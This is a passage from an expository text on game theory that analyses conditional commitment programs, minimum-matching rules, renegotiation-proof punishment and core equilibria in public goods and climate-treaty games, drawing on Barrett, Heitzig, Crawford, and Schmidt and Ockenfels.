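A threat to withdraw deters defection only if players expect the others to carry it out. Suppose all five players announce unanimity programs, and player 5 then switches to "never" before anyone acts. If the programs are final, everyone gets 1. But if the other four can rewrite theirs, they can lower their quorum to 4 and get 1.6 each. Player 5 then gets 2.6, so the threat gave player 5 no reason to contribute.

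Player 4 can now do the same. The remaining three would lower their quorum to 3 and get 1.2 each, while player 4's payoff would rise from 1.6 to 2.2. The process stops there, because two contributors would not break even. Rewriting reduces the number of contributors from five to three, and the players who refuse first get the highest payoffs.

Barrett derives the general limit for international treaties. The model assumes that countries are collectively as well as individually rational, so they will not carry out a punishment if they would all prefer to renegotiate. In the notation used here, the *n* − 1 players who remain after a defection prefer stopping to carrying on only if θ(*n* − 1) ≤ 1. Full contribution can therefore survive renegotiation only if

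*n* ≤ 1 + 1/θ

With θ = 0.4, the limit is three players. Barrett finds the same limit when the game repeats indefinitely, even if countries care about the future almost as much as the present.

Larger groups can meet this condition only when they have little to gain from cooperating. In one of Barrett's examples, contributing costs a country 149 and gives 1 to every country, itself included. Up to 150 countries can then sustain full cooperation, because the 149 left after a defection would only break even if they kept contributing. But with all 150 contributing, each country gains only 1, since it spends 149 and receives 150.

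Many treaties take effect only once a minimum number of countries have ratified them, a rule that resembles a quorum. Barrett observes that most treaties end up with more members than the minimum, and suggests that the rule usually serves to coordinate countries rather than to deter free-riding. If it deterred free-riding, membership should settle at the minimum, because the treaty would take effect whether or not another country joined.

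### Smaller threats and different punishments

Barrett's calculation compares everyone carrying on with everyone stopping. In *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*, Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011) note in their review of earlier work that a threat that only some players will withdraw can be more credible, because players who withdraw while others carry on may not want to return.

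Suppose *s* players withdraw in response to a defector and the rest continue. Each player who withdrew gets 1 + θ(*n* − 1 − *s*). If all of them returned, each would get θ(*n* − 1). They prefer to stay out if *s* is at most 1/θ. Deterring the defector requires *s* to be at least 1/θ − 1, so both conditions hold when

1/θ − 1 ≤ *s* ≤ 1/θ

For θ = 0.4, *s* must lie between 1.5 and 2.5, so exactly two other players should withdraw, as happens in the ten-player example when someone with a quorum of 10 defects. The two who withdraw get 3.8 each and would get only 3.6 by returning, so they would refuse to rewrite their programs. But if the defector had a quorum of 7 or 4, all nine remaining players would gain by agreeing to contribute, which would give them 3.6 each. So if the group can rewrite its programs, only the threat against the strictest players is credible.

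Programs that name particular players can extend this protection to everyone. Suppose nine players form three groups of three, and each player contributes if both partners do. When all nine contribute, each gets 3.6. If one defects, that player's two partners stop and the other six carry on:

| Player | Payoff after the defection | Payoff if the two partners returned |
|---|---|---|
| Defector | 3.4 | 4.2 |
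| Each of the defector's partners | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Each of the other six | 2.4 | 3.2 |

The defector loses 0.2, and the partners have no reason to return. A single fault also leaves six contributors, whichever program fails. Side payments would undermine this arrangement, however. The six remaining contributors would each gain 0.8 if the partners returned, and the partners would each lose only 0.2, so a small payment could persuade the partners to return. The defector would then get 4.2 and would have gained by defecting.

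In repeated games, players can avoid the problem by making the defector contribute more later. Heitzig and colleagues propose a rule called Linear Compensation for contributions of any size. It raises the next target of a player who has fallen short and lowers everyone else's, so that the total stays the same:

new target = original target + factor × (own shortfall − average shortfall)

Suppose five players have a target of 0.5 each, the factor is 2, and one player contributes only 0.4. The average shortfall is 0.02, so that player's next target is 0.66 and everyone else's is 0.46. With θ = 0.4, each of the other players loses 0.04 in the first round and saves 0.04 in the second. The defector gains 0.06 in the first round but has to contribute 0.16 more than the original target in the second.

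The innocent players benefit from carrying out this punishment, so they have no reason to forgive the shortfall. Heitzig and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on costs, benefits and patience, no player or group gains by abandoning the rule, and nobody can persuade all the others to replace it. They contrast their rule with the Kyoto Protocol's, which added 1.3 times a country's shortfall to its next target. In their model, the Kyoto rule pushes total contributions above the optimal level, because the other countries' targets don't fall to compensate.

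Linear Compensation requires future rounds and a defector who can contribute more than the original target. Neither condition holds when five players play once and each has a single unit to contribute. Programs that match the lowest contribution can at least reduce their own contributions in proportion to the shortfall, but the reduction still affects everyone, not just the defector.

In a one-shot game, the players can instead make their programs impossible to rewrite, for example by putting them in a smart contract. A defector then cannot expect the others to lower their quorum. But the players cannot lower it when a program fails by accident, either.

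## What happens when programs match the lowest contribution?

When players can contribute any part of their unit, a defector may hold back only a tenth of it. A minimum-matching program can then reduce its own contribution by the same amount, because it matches the lowest contribution among the other players, up to its own cap.

If all five players submit such programs, no program contributes more than any other, so they all contribute the same amount. That amount cannot exceed anyone's cap, so the largest consistent outcome is for everyone to contribute the lowest cap. With caps of 1, 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, all five players contribute 0.6.

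If each program starts at its cap and then matches the lowest contribution, they all reach this outcome of 0.6 after one round.

When everyone contributes *m* in the linear game, each player gets

payoff = 1 − *m* + θ*nm* = 1 + (θ*n* − 1)*m*

With five players and θ = 0.4, each player's payoff is 1 + *m* when everyone contributes *m*. A player who runs a minimum-matching program never gets less than 1, whatever programs the others submit, because nobody contributes less than that player does.

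### Why every common level is an equilibrium

Suppose all five players declare a cap of 0.3, so that each gets 1.3. A player who raises their cap changes nothing, because the other four still stop at 0.3. A player who lowers it to 0.2 brings everyone down to 0.2 and gets 1.2. Replacing the program with an unconditional contribution doesn't help either, because the others match it only up to 0.3. The same argument works for any shared cap from 0 to 1.

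The caps form an equilibrium exactly when at least two players share the lowest one, so they don't all have to be equal. With caps of (0.3, 0.3, 1, 1, 1), neither of the first two players can raise the common contribution alone. With (0.3, 0.5, 1, 1, 1), the first player can raise their cap to 0.5 and increase everyone's payoff from 1.3 to 1.5.

Poor equilibria are fragile, however, because they depend on players choosing caps they have no reason to choose. A cap of 1, the full unit, weakly dominates any lower cap *c*. If the lowest cap among the other players, *L*, is at most *c*, both choices lead everyone to contribute *L*. If *L* is higher than *c*, a cap of 1 gives the player 1 + *L*, and a cap of *c* gives only 1 + *c*.

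In *Fundraising through Competition*, Orzen (2008) considers a fundraiser who asks everyone for a bid and then requires each person to contribute at least the lowest bid. He finds that there is an equilibrium at every contribution level, but that bidding the full endowment is weakly dominant as long as full contribution is best for the group.

Quorums above the break-even level have no such dominant choice, because a player with a high quorum can sometimes free-ride on a smaller group of contributors, whereas a player with a low cap can't free-ride on matching programs, which lower their contributions to match. A cap of 1 is therefore dominant only when the other players use matching programs. If the other four contributed unconditionally, a cap of 1 would yield 2 and a cap of 0 would yield 2.6.

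### Comparison with minimum-effort games

Economists have mostly studied the effect of the lowest contribution in minimum-effort games, where it determines how much of the good the group gets. The best-known experiment is by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Each player chose an effort from 1 to 7. Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, gives the payoff in dollars as

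payoff = 0.2 × (lowest effort) − 0.1 × (own effort) + 0.6

If everyone chooses 7, each player gets $1.30, and if everyone chooses 1, each gets $0.70. Everyone choosing the same level is an equilibrium at all seven levels, because a player who lowers their effort by one step saves 10 cents but loses 20 from the lower minimum, while raising it by one step costs 10 cents and doesn't raise the minimum. But a player who chooses 7 when someone else chooses 1 gets only $0.10, because the extra effort is wasted.

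Matching programs remove this risk. Suppose the good in the five-player example depended only on the lowest contribution, so that a player who contributes *x* would receive 1 − *x* + 2 × (lowest contribution). When all five contribute the same amount, the payoff is the same as in the linear game. The table compares the two games from one player's point of view.

| Lowest amount among the others | Minimum-effort game: contribute 1 | Minimum-effort game: contribute 0 | Matching programs: cap of 1 | Matching programs: cap of 0 |
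|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

For matching programs, the first column refers to the others' caps. A player never does worse with a cap of 1 than with a cap of 0. In the minimum-effort game, by contrast, a player who contributes 1 can lose everything.

If players can choose only 0 or 1 in the minimum-effort game, contributing is worthwhile only when the chance that all the others contribute is at least one half. Crawford derives this condition for a version in which hunters must all cooperate to catch a stag. If the others decide independently, that requires each to be at least 84% likely to contribute in a group of five and 95% in a group of 15. Crawford notes that most people accept the risk in small groups but not in large ones.

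The experiment confirmed that this risk matters. *When and Why*, Devetag and Ortmann's survey of coordination experiments, reports that groups of 14 to 16 people who played for ten rounds quickly fell to the worst of the seven equilibria. Van Huyck and colleagues then removed the cost of exceeding the minimum, and play soon converged to the highest effort. When they restored the cost, effort collapsed again, even though the players had just seen that they could all do better.

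The version without the cost gives players the same incentives as choosing a cap, because a high choice can raise the minimum but costs nothing by itself. Its results are therefore fair evidence that people can find the best equilibrium under this rule, at least when they all benefit equally from a higher minimum.

Crawford compares the minimum-effort game to a faculty meeting that cannot start until every member has arrived. Everyone would like it to start on time, but those who come early waste time waiting. With programs that match the lowest contribution, it is as if nobody left their office until the slowest member was ready. Members could then declare themselves ready on time without risking a wait at the meeting.

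### Punishment in proportion to the shortfall

Suppose everyone has a cap of 1 and one player cuts their contribution by δ. The other four programs copy the cut. The player saves δ but loses 0.4 × 5δ = 2δ in benefits from the good, for a net loss of δ. In general, the loss is (θ*n* − 1)δ, so the punishment is proportional to the cut.

The table shows what happens if one player contributes 0.9 instead of 1. The unanimity programs in it contribute a full unit if all the others do, and otherwise nothing.

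| Programs of the other four | Their contributions | Payoff to the player who gives 0.9 | Payoff to each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute unconditionally | 1 | 2.06 | 1.96 |
| Match the lowest | 0.9 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| Unanimity | 0 | 0.46 | 1.36 |

Strict unanimity programs and matching programs both deter a player from cutting its contribution to 0.9, but the group loses much less under matching if the cut was a mistake. A rounding error in one program would end cooperation in a group of strict unanimity programs but barely affect a group of matching programs.

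If one program crashes and contributes nothing, however, the other four match it and contribute nothing, as they would under unanimity.

### What it costs to follow the lowest cap

Players may declare less than the full unit even though they have no incentive to, perhaps because they misread the rules or don't trust them. Under minimum matching, everyone then contributes only the lowest amount declared.

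Suppose that each player's cap is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 − η and 1, independently of the others. On average, *n* such caps divide the interval into *n* + 1 equal parts, so the expected position of the lowest is 1/(*n* + 1) of the way up. The expected common contribution is therefore

1 − η + η/(*n* + 1) = 1 − η*n*/(*n* + 1)

| Players | Average cap, η = 0.3 | Expected lowest cap, η = 0.3 | Average cap, η = 1 | Expected lowest cap, η = 1 |
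|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

With five players and η = 0.3, the average payoff is 1.75, compared with 1.85 if everyone contributed their own cap. When caps vary this little, adding players lowers the payoff only slightly, since the common level cannot fall below 0.7. But when caps range from 0 to 1, a group of 50 achieves almost nothing, even though its members are willing to contribute half a unit on average.

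### When players benefit unequally

In the linear game, a player with marginal return θᵢ gets 1 + (θᵢ*n* − 1)*m* when everyone contributes *m*, and so wants the highest common level if θᵢ is above 1/*n* and zero if it is below. Players who value the good differently therefore agree on the level if they are all on the same side of 1/*n*. If even one player wants zero, everyone contributes zero, as under unanimity.

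Players can disagree by degrees if each additional unit costs more than the one before. Suppose three players each get

payoff = β × (total contributions) − *x*²/2

where *x* is the player's own contribution and β is 2, 2.5 and 3 for players 1, 2 and 3. Without programs, each player contributes until the next unit would cost as much as it returns to them, which happens at *x* = β. The total is 7.5.

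If all three players contribute the same amount *m*, a player gets 3β*m* − *m*²/2, which is highest at *m* = 3β. The players therefore prefer common levels of 6, 7.5 and 9. Setting the cap at one's preferred level is weakly dominant among matching programs, because a lower cap could only hold the group below that level and a higher cap could only let the group go above it. Player 1 has the lowest cap, so everyone contributes 6.

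| Outcome | Payoff to player 1 | Payoff to player 2 | Payoff to player 3 | Total contributions | Sum of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programs (2, 2.5 and 3) | 13.0 | 15.6 | 18.0 | 7.5 | 46.6 |
| Minimum matching (6 each) | 18.0 | 27.0 | 36.0 | 18.0 | 81.0 |
| Highest sum of payoffs (7.5 each) | 16.9 | 28.1 | 39.4 | 22.5 | 84.4 |

Matching makes every player better off and achieves 91% of the possible gain. The players miss the remaining 9% because player 1 would rather stop at 6 than go on to 7.5. Players 2 and 3 would together gain 4.5 from the higher level, while player 1 would lose only about 1.1, so a side payment could persuade player 1 to raise their cap.

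Greater differences in β cause a more serious problem, because minimum matching can leave a player worse off than having no programs. If β is 1, 2 and 3, the players contribute 1, 2 and 3 without programs, and player 1 gets 5.5. Under minimum matching, player 1 sets the common level at 3 and gets only 4.5. Player 1 has to triple their contribution, while player 3 still contributes 3.

Player 1 can refuse to contribute 3 and keep the payoff of 5.5 if the programs of players 2 and 3 never go below the amounts those players would choose without programs. If player 1 contributed 1 and both programs copied this, players 2 and 3 would contribute less than those amounts. Player 1 would then get 2.5, and would do better by contributing 3.

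The programs can avoid this conflict by matching increases instead of levels. *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* measures each player's action as the amount added to what they would contribute anyway. If all three players add the same amount *a*, each gains 2β*a* − *a*²/2 compared with having no programs. This is positive for small *a*, even for the player who values the good least, because each player roughly breaks even on their own first extra unit and also benefits from the units the other two add.

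Player 1's preferred increase is 2, which is the lowest of the three, so the players contribute 3, 4 and 5.

| Outcome | Payoff to player 1 | Payoff to player 2 | Payoff to player 3 | Total contributions | Sum of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programs (1, 2 and 3) | 5.5 | 10.0 | 13.5 | 6 | 29.0 |
| Matching levels (3 each) | 4.5 | 13.5 | 22.5 | 9 | 40.5 |
| Matching increases (3, 4 and 5) | 7.5 | 16.0 | 23.5 | 12 | 47.0 |
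| Highest sum of payoffs (6 each) | 0.0 | 18.0 | 36.0 | 18 | 54.0 |

All three players do better by matching increases than by matching levels, but agreeing on the starting points is difficult. If player 1 convinced the others that it would have contributed nothing on its own, the three would contribute 3, 5 and 6, and player 1 would get 9.5 instead of 7.5.

Players can also match the lowest proposal while dividing the cost by a formula. *The impact of burden sharing rules on the voluntary provision* (Kesternich, Lange and Sturm, 2014) compares such formulas for four players with 20 tokens each, two with a marginal return of 0.7 and two with 0.3. Equal contributions benefit even the low-return players, who get back 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 tokens for each token they contribute. But if all four contribute everything, the low-return players end with 24 tokens each and the other two with 56 each.

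One alternative is for each player to propose a total contribution for the group, with the lowest proposal binding everyone. Each player with high returns then pays 45% of the total and each player with low returns pays 5%, which gives all four the same payoff. Proposals should stop at about 44 tokens, because the players with high returns then run out of money and only the other two could contribute more. Everyone ends with about 31, which is better than 24 for the players with low returns, but the payoffs sum to 124 instead of 160. Kesternich and colleagues point out that under the equal-contribution rule, people who dislike inequality may propose low amounts to keep the gap small, so the group may never reach 160.

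### Matching something other than the lowest contribution

One cautious player can still hold back the whole group if all the other players use programs that match the average of the others' contributions instead of the lowest. Once contributions settle, the program that gives the most must be giving the average of what the others give, which is possible only if none of them gives less. For example, if four programs match the average and the fifth player always contributes 0.3, all five settle at 0.3. If the four programs start at a full unit each, their contributions fall towards 0.3, closing a quarter of the remaining gap in each round.

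Matching the average leads to a different result from matching the lowest contribution when some players contribute unconditionally. Suppose two players always contribute 1, two match the average and the fifth keeps its unit. The two matching programs then contribute two thirds each, and the defector gets 2.33, more than the 2 it would get by contributing. If those two programs matched the lowest contribution instead, they would contribute nothing and the defector would get 1.8. Averaging therefore weakens the punishment in cases where unconditional contributors already make defection more tempting.

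A program could instead match the second-lowest contribution. If one player keeps their unit, the second-lowest contribution among the others is still 1 for each of the other four players, so they still contribute 1. The defector gets 2.6, so full contribution is not an equilibrium, for the same reason that it fails when all five players have a quorum of 4.

If one player never contributes, however, the other four can sustain full contributions by matching the second-lowest contribution. This rule disregards only one low contributor, so if one of the four contributes less, the other three do too. Each of the four gets 1.6 and would get 1 by defecting.

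In coordination games, it helps if one low choice cannot ruin the outcome for the rest, as in experiments Crawford describes where payoffs depended on the group's median effort. Players did best by matching the median, so they had no reason to deviate from it. In the linear public goods game, players do want to contribute less, and a rule that does not respond to one player's contribution cannot deter that player from doing so.

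A more promising way to soften the rule is to copy only part of a shortfall. With θ = 0.4, the other players' total cut must be at least 1.5 times the defector's to cancel the defector's gain, but if four programs copy the shortfall in full, their total cut is four times the defector's. Each program could instead contribute 1 minus 40% of the gap between 1 and the lowest contribution among the others. The table shows the outcome under each rule when one player keeps their whole unit.

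| Rule used by the other four | Their contributions | Payoff to the defector | Payoff to each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the lowest | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Match the average | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Match the second-lowest | 1 | 2.60 | 1.60 |
| Copy 40% of the shortfall | 0.6 | 1.96 | 1.36 |

Partial copying is just enough to deter a defector, who gets 1.96 instead of 2, and it preserves over a third of the other players' gain from cooperation. But it no longer guarantees that nobody contributes more than the lowest contributor. If three programs failed, the other two would still contribute 0.6 each and end with 0.88 each, less than if they had kept everything.

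In another approach, players choose their own matching rates. *Commitment and Matching Contributions to Public Goods* (Boadway, Song and Tremblay, 2006) develops a 1978 model by Joel Guttman in which two countries, say Rome and Greece, first announce how much they will add to each unit the other contributes. If Rome adds *m* for each Greek unit and Greece adds μ for each Roman one, a unit of the good costs Rome 1/(1 + μ) when Rome contributes directly and *m*/(1 + *m*) when it adds to a Greek contribution.

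Adding to the other country's contribution is cheaper as long as *m* × μ is below 1, so both countries raise their rates until the product reaches 1. With rates of 2 and one half, for example, Rome pays two thirds of every unit and Greece one third, whichever contributes first. Boadway and colleagues show that the result is efficient and that each country pays according to how much it values an additional unit. Minimum matching cannot adjust the shares this way. Its advantage is that each player's cap limits what they may have to pay, whereas a matching rate commits a country to add to whatever the other gives.

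### Uniform common commitments in climate negotiations

The closest practical counterpart to minimum matching is the proposal for a single climate commitment that applies to every country. In the Kyoto negotiations, governments tried to agree on a separate emissions target for each developed country. Under the Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own pledge. In *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) argue that countries should instead negotiate one number, such as a minimum carbon price, and that the lowest proposal should bind all participants. They support this argument with a game-theoretic model and a laboratory experiment.

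In the model, a self-interested country that chooses its own pledge offers nothing, because the pledge has no effect on what others do. Separate targets that need everyone's consent can work, but almost any division of the effort that leaves each country better off is an equilibrium. Each country prefers a division in which the others do more, and no division is the obvious choice. When the lowest proposal sets a common commitment for all, the country that made it can raise everyone's commitment by raising its own proposal, and no country has to do more than it proposed.

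Schmidt and Ockenfels illustrate this with four players who differ in wealth and in how much they gain from the good. Two of them gain nothing more once total contributions reach 300, and the other two gain nothing more after 340. If all four take part, the first two propose 75 each and the others propose 85. All four then contribute 75, for a total of 300, which also maximises the group's payoff. But if the only participants were the two players with a marginal return of 0.4, each would get back only 0.8 for each unit they both contributed, so both would propose zero.

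Which number the programs match also matters. In the three-player examples above, a given contribution costs everyone the same, so equal contributions are the cheapest way to reach a given total. But if one country can cut emissions more cheaply than another, requiring equal cuts would waste money. With a common carbon price, each country cuts emissions until the next tonne would cost more than the price, so the cheapest cuts happen first, whichever country they are in. For other purposes, Schmidt and Ockenfels suggest a common proportion, such as a share of national income paid into a climate fund.

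The main weakness is that countries may stay out. In the earlier example with β = 2, 2.5 and 3, suppose player 1 stays out and contributes 2, while players 2 and 3 match only each other. They settle on 5 each, and player 1 gets 22 instead of the 18 it would get by joining. Schmidt and Ockenfels acknowledge that the more a negotiation achieves, the more a country can gain by avoiding it.

Programs that match every player, whether or not they have joined, remove this option, but they also let the least willing country set the level for all. Schmidt and Ockenfels expect that some of the 192 countries would always refuse an ambitious policy, so a rule that included all of them would prevent any cooperation. They therefore favour the economist William Nordhaus's proposal to start with a club of large emitters, such as the United States, the European Union, China and Japan. Members would negotiate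 a common price and later draw in other countries by taxing their exports at the border and giving financial help to those that join.

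## How do continuous contributions change the set of equilibria?

Minimum-matching programs make everyone contribute the same amount, or add the same amount to what they would give anyway, but players who benefit unequally might all prefer an unequal division. Jobst Heitzig's *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* allows for this by letting each player submit a conditional commitment function, which specifies the most the player will contribute for each combination of the others' contributions. Threshold and minimum-matching programs are special cases of these functions.

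With these functions, the five-player example has infinitely many equilibrium outcomes instead of 17. Far fewer of them remain equilibrium outcomes if groups of players can change their functions together.

### How the functions determine an outcome

Call player *i*'s function *c*ᵢ and their contribution *a*ᵢ. An outcome is feasible if every player stays within the limit set by their own function:

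*a*ᵢ ≤ *c*ᵢ(contributions of the others)

As with threshold programs, the mechanism selects the largest feasible outcome. Every player then contributes exactly their limit, because a player below it could give more without breaking anyone's condition. If players would contribute something even without commitments, *a*ᵢ measures only what they add to that amount.

Heitzig accepts only functions that never fall as the others give more. This guarantees a single largest feasible outcome because, as with threshold programs, giving each player the higher of their contributions in two feasible outcomes produces another feasible outcome. Without the restriction, several outcomes could be feasible with none larger than the rest, as with two programs that each do the opposite of the other.

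The calculation is easy when every function depends only on the total. Reischmann points out that one can add up the offers at each possible total and take the highest total that the offers match. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* gives an example with four countries that cut carbon emissions. Country A passes a law offering 1 gigatonne of cuts for every 2 that the world makes, up to 10. Countries B, C and D each offer 8 if the world cuts at least 30. The highest total that the offers match is 34, so A owes 10 and the others owe 8 each.

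If D had passed no law, the offers could never exceed 26, and B and C would owe nothing. A would owe nothing either, because with no other country making cuts, its cut would have to equal half of itself, which is possible only if it is zero.

The same paper notes that equilibria in these functions are program equilibria for a restricted class of programs.

### Specific offers and general offers

Two types of function matter most for Heitzig's results. With a step function, a player names a target contribution for each player, then contributes their own if all the others contribute at least theirs, and nothing otherwise. With an indifference-curve function, the player names a target payoff and offers the largest contribution that still leaves them with that payoff. An indifference curve is a set of outcomes that a person values equally.

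In the two-player game with θ = 0.6, a player who gives *a* while the other gives *b* gets 1 − 0.4*a* + 0.6*b*. If both give 0.6, each gets 1.12. A player who insists on a payoff of at least 1.12 can give up to 1.5*b* − 0.3, within the limits of 0 and 1. The table compares this rule with a step function aimed at the same outcome.

| Other player's contribution | Step function offers | Indifference-curve function offers |
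|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

If at least one player uses the step function, both contribute 0.6. If both use the more general indifference-curve functions, the largest feasible outcome is for each to contribute a full unit and get a payoff of 1.2, which is better than the outcome they had in mind.

They also leave room for exploitation. The second player would still offer a full unit if the first gave only about 0.87, and the first would then get a payoff of 1.25. The players can prevent this by raising their target payoff to 1.2, which changes the offer to 1.5*b* − 0.5. If one player then cuts their contribution by a small amount δ, the other cuts theirs by 1.5δ. The player who cut first saves 0.4δ but loses 0.9δ, and so ends up worse off.

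### Which outcomes are equilibria?

Heitzig's first theorem is that an outcome is a Nash equilibrium outcome of the mechanism if and only if it leaves no player worse off than the unconditional equilibrium would. In the unconditional equilibrium, everyone contributes what they would choose without any commitments.

The proof follows the one for yes-or-no contributions, with step functions in place of quorums. If a player offers less than their share, all the others drop to their unconditional contributions, and a player who would be worse off under an outcome can withdraw.

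In the linear game, a player's unconditional payoff is 1. The payoff from an outcome is 1 − *a*ᵢ + θ × total, so the theorem requires

*a*ᵢ ≤ θ × total

for every player. With θ = 0.4, nobody may contribute more than 40% of the total.

| Contributions | Total | 40% of the total | Possible in equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.20 | yes |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.60 | yes |
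| 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2.0 | 0.80 | no |
| 1, 1, 0.4, 0, 0 | 2.4 | 0.96 | no |
| 1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2.5 | 1.00 | yes |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 3.0 | 1.20 | yes |

The second row comes from Reischmann, who proved the same result for the linear game with contributions in steps of 0.01. In this example, each player offers their own amount on condition that the total reaches 1.5. The player who gives 0.5 ends with a payoff of 1.1 and the one who gives 0.1 ends with 1.5, so players can contribute unequal amounts in equilibrium.

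The 17 outcomes of the yes-or-no game are the ones in this set where every contribution is 0 or 1. An equilibrium with positive contributions still needs at least three contributors, because with only two, one would provide at least half the total. But the contributions can now be arbitrarily small, because the condition still holds if they all shrink by the same factor. In the yes-or-no game, the total contribution in equilibrium is either 0 or at least 3 units.

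The condition excludes little. Five contributions drawn at random between 0 and 1 would satisfy it about 80% of the time, compared with 17 of the 32 yes-or-no outcomes (53%). So the theorem shows that cooperation is possible but gives little reason to expect any particular amount.

When costs rise with each unit, the equilibria also include contributions that are too high. In Heitzig's example, each of *N* players gets

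payoff = total contributions − *q*²/2

where *q* is the player's own contribution. Without commitments everyone contributes 1, and the payoffs sum to *N*(*N* − 1/2). The best common level is *N*, which raises the sum to *N*³/2. For five players, that is an increase from 22.5 to 62.5, and the ratio between the two sums grows roughly in proportion to the size of the group.

Yet with five players, every common level from 1 to 9 is an equilibrium. At 9, the players contribute nearly twice the efficient level of 5 and are no better off than if they had made no commitments. No single player can bring the group down to 5, because under the others' step functions, any reduction lowers their contributions to 1.

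*Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* reports that simulated learning agents sometimes overshot in this way. It tests a variant in which players rank their own offers, so the mechanism does not always have to choose the largest feasible outcome.

### Outcomes that groups cannot improve on

Players who can talk to one another may change their functions together. In a strong Nash equilibrium, no group of any size can make all its members better off by doing so. All five players contributing 0.1 is an equilibrium but not a strong one, because all five would gain by agreeing on 0.2.

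Heitzig's second theorem is that the outcomes of strong equilibria are exactly those in the core. An outcome is in the core if no group could make all its members better off by choosing its own contributions while everyone outside the group returned to their unconditional contributions.

Step functions again show why. Suppose everyone has submitted a step function aimed at a core outcome, and a group then changes its functions. If the group still meets the outsiders' conditions, its members contribute at least as much as before and the outsiders contribute no more, so the members cannot all gain. If the group does not meet them, the outsiders contribute nothing, and by the definition of the core, the members cannot all gain on their own.

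Conversely, a group that could do better alone can submit step functions that target its own plan. Any contributions from outsiders only add to the members' payoffs.

In the five-player linear game, the core consists of the outcomes in which at least three players contribute their full unit. If three players held something back, they could each add the same small amount and get back 1.2 times that amount, and the other two would gain as well. If only two held back, each would get back only 0.8 times what they added, so they would not agree to add more. Smaller groups that break away would lose the others' contributions and could not make up for them.

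Reischmann gives an example with contributions of (1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5), where the first three players get 1.6 each and the other two get 2.1 each. The last two would get only 2 each under full contribution, so they would reject it.

This is a much stronger restriction than in the yes-or-no game, where 16 of the 17 equilibrium outcomes, all but the one with no contributors, are in the core. With continuous contributions, a combination drawn at random would almost certainly be outside the core.

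Group deviations can also rule out outcomes that are efficient and leave everyone better off than the unconditional equilibrium. Heitzig applies the theory to three firms that can restrict their output to keep prices up. The higher prices are a public good among the firms, although their customers pay for it. When the firms compete normally, each sells 0.75 units and earns about 0.56. Their joint profit is highest if they cut output by a total of 0.75 units.

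Suppose the cuts are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.05. The firms then earn 0.60, 0.60 and 1.05, so none gains by withdrawing alone. But the first two could leave together, each cut about 0.19 and earn 0.63, even if the third firm returned to full output. An efficient division of the cuts is in the core only if no firm cuts more than 0.375 and no two firms together cut more than about 0.656. Heitzig's choice of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.2 meets both conditions.

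### When the highest total payoff is out of reach

The outcome with the highest total payoff may lie outside the core. In another of Heitzig's examples, three countries cut emissions, and each gets

payoff = β × (total cuts) − *q*²/(2γ)

where *q* is the country's own cut. The values of β, the benefit per unit cut, are 1, 1.5 and 2. The values of γ are 2, 1 and 1.5, and a higher γ means cheaper cuts. Country 1 therefore has the cheapest cuts and the least to gain from them.

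| Outcome | Cuts by countries 1, 2 and 3 | Payoff to country 1 | Payoff to country 2 | Payoff to country 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitments | 2, 1.5, 3 | 5.5 | 8.6 | 10.0 | 24.1 |
| Highest sum of payoffs | 9, 4.5, 6.75 | 0.0 | 20.3 | 25.3 | 45.6 |
| One outcome in the core | 5.5, 5.5, 8.25 | 11.7 | 13.8 | 15.8 | 41.3 |

Maximising the sum requires country 1 to make the largest cuts and leaves it with nothing. By the first theorem, this outcome is not an equilibrium, because country 1 could withdraw alone and get at least 5.5. Heitzig is therefore right that it is not a strong equilibrium, but wrong that it is an ordinary one. For the same reason, the paper's remark that every efficient outcome is possible in equilibrium holds only for outcomes that leave nobody worse off than the unconditional equilibrium.

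The core outcome in the last row achieves about 80% of the possible gain. The countries could get closer to the maximum if countries 2 and 3 paid country 1 for its cheap cuts. Conditional commitment functions can include such payments, since Heitzig's general theorem covers players who choose several kinds of action at once.

The core can also be empty, and then no strong equilibrium exists. Heitzig proves that the core is not empty when each player's benefit and cost are separate terms and an extra contribution never becomes less valuable as the total grows. The linear game and the three-country example both meet these conditions.

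Heitzig describes the mechanism as apparently the first one-shot mechanism to produce exactly the core in public goods games. But Bagnoli and Lipman (1989) had already obtained the core from a game of private contributions in *Provision of Public Goods*. Bagnoli et al. explain in *Voluntary provision of public goods* that this earlier game concerns whether a group provides a good at all. Its result relies on equilibria that survive small mistakes once players have discarded their dominated strategies, whereas Heitzig's relies on stability against deviations by groups.

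### What each class of program can reach

The following table compares the main classes of program in the five-player linear game with θ = 0.4.

| Programs | Outcomes possible in equilibrium | Those in the core |
|---|---|---|
| Common quorum among the contributors | 17 outcomes with contributions of 0 or 1 | the 16 with three or more contributors |
| Conditions on named contributors | the same 17 | the same 16 |
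| Minimum matching by all five | any equal contribution from 0 to 1 | 1 each |
| "I give *x* if the total is at least *y*" | every outcome where nobody gives more than 40% of the total | every outcome where at least three players give a full unit |
| General conditional commitment functions | the same as in the row above | the same as in the row above |

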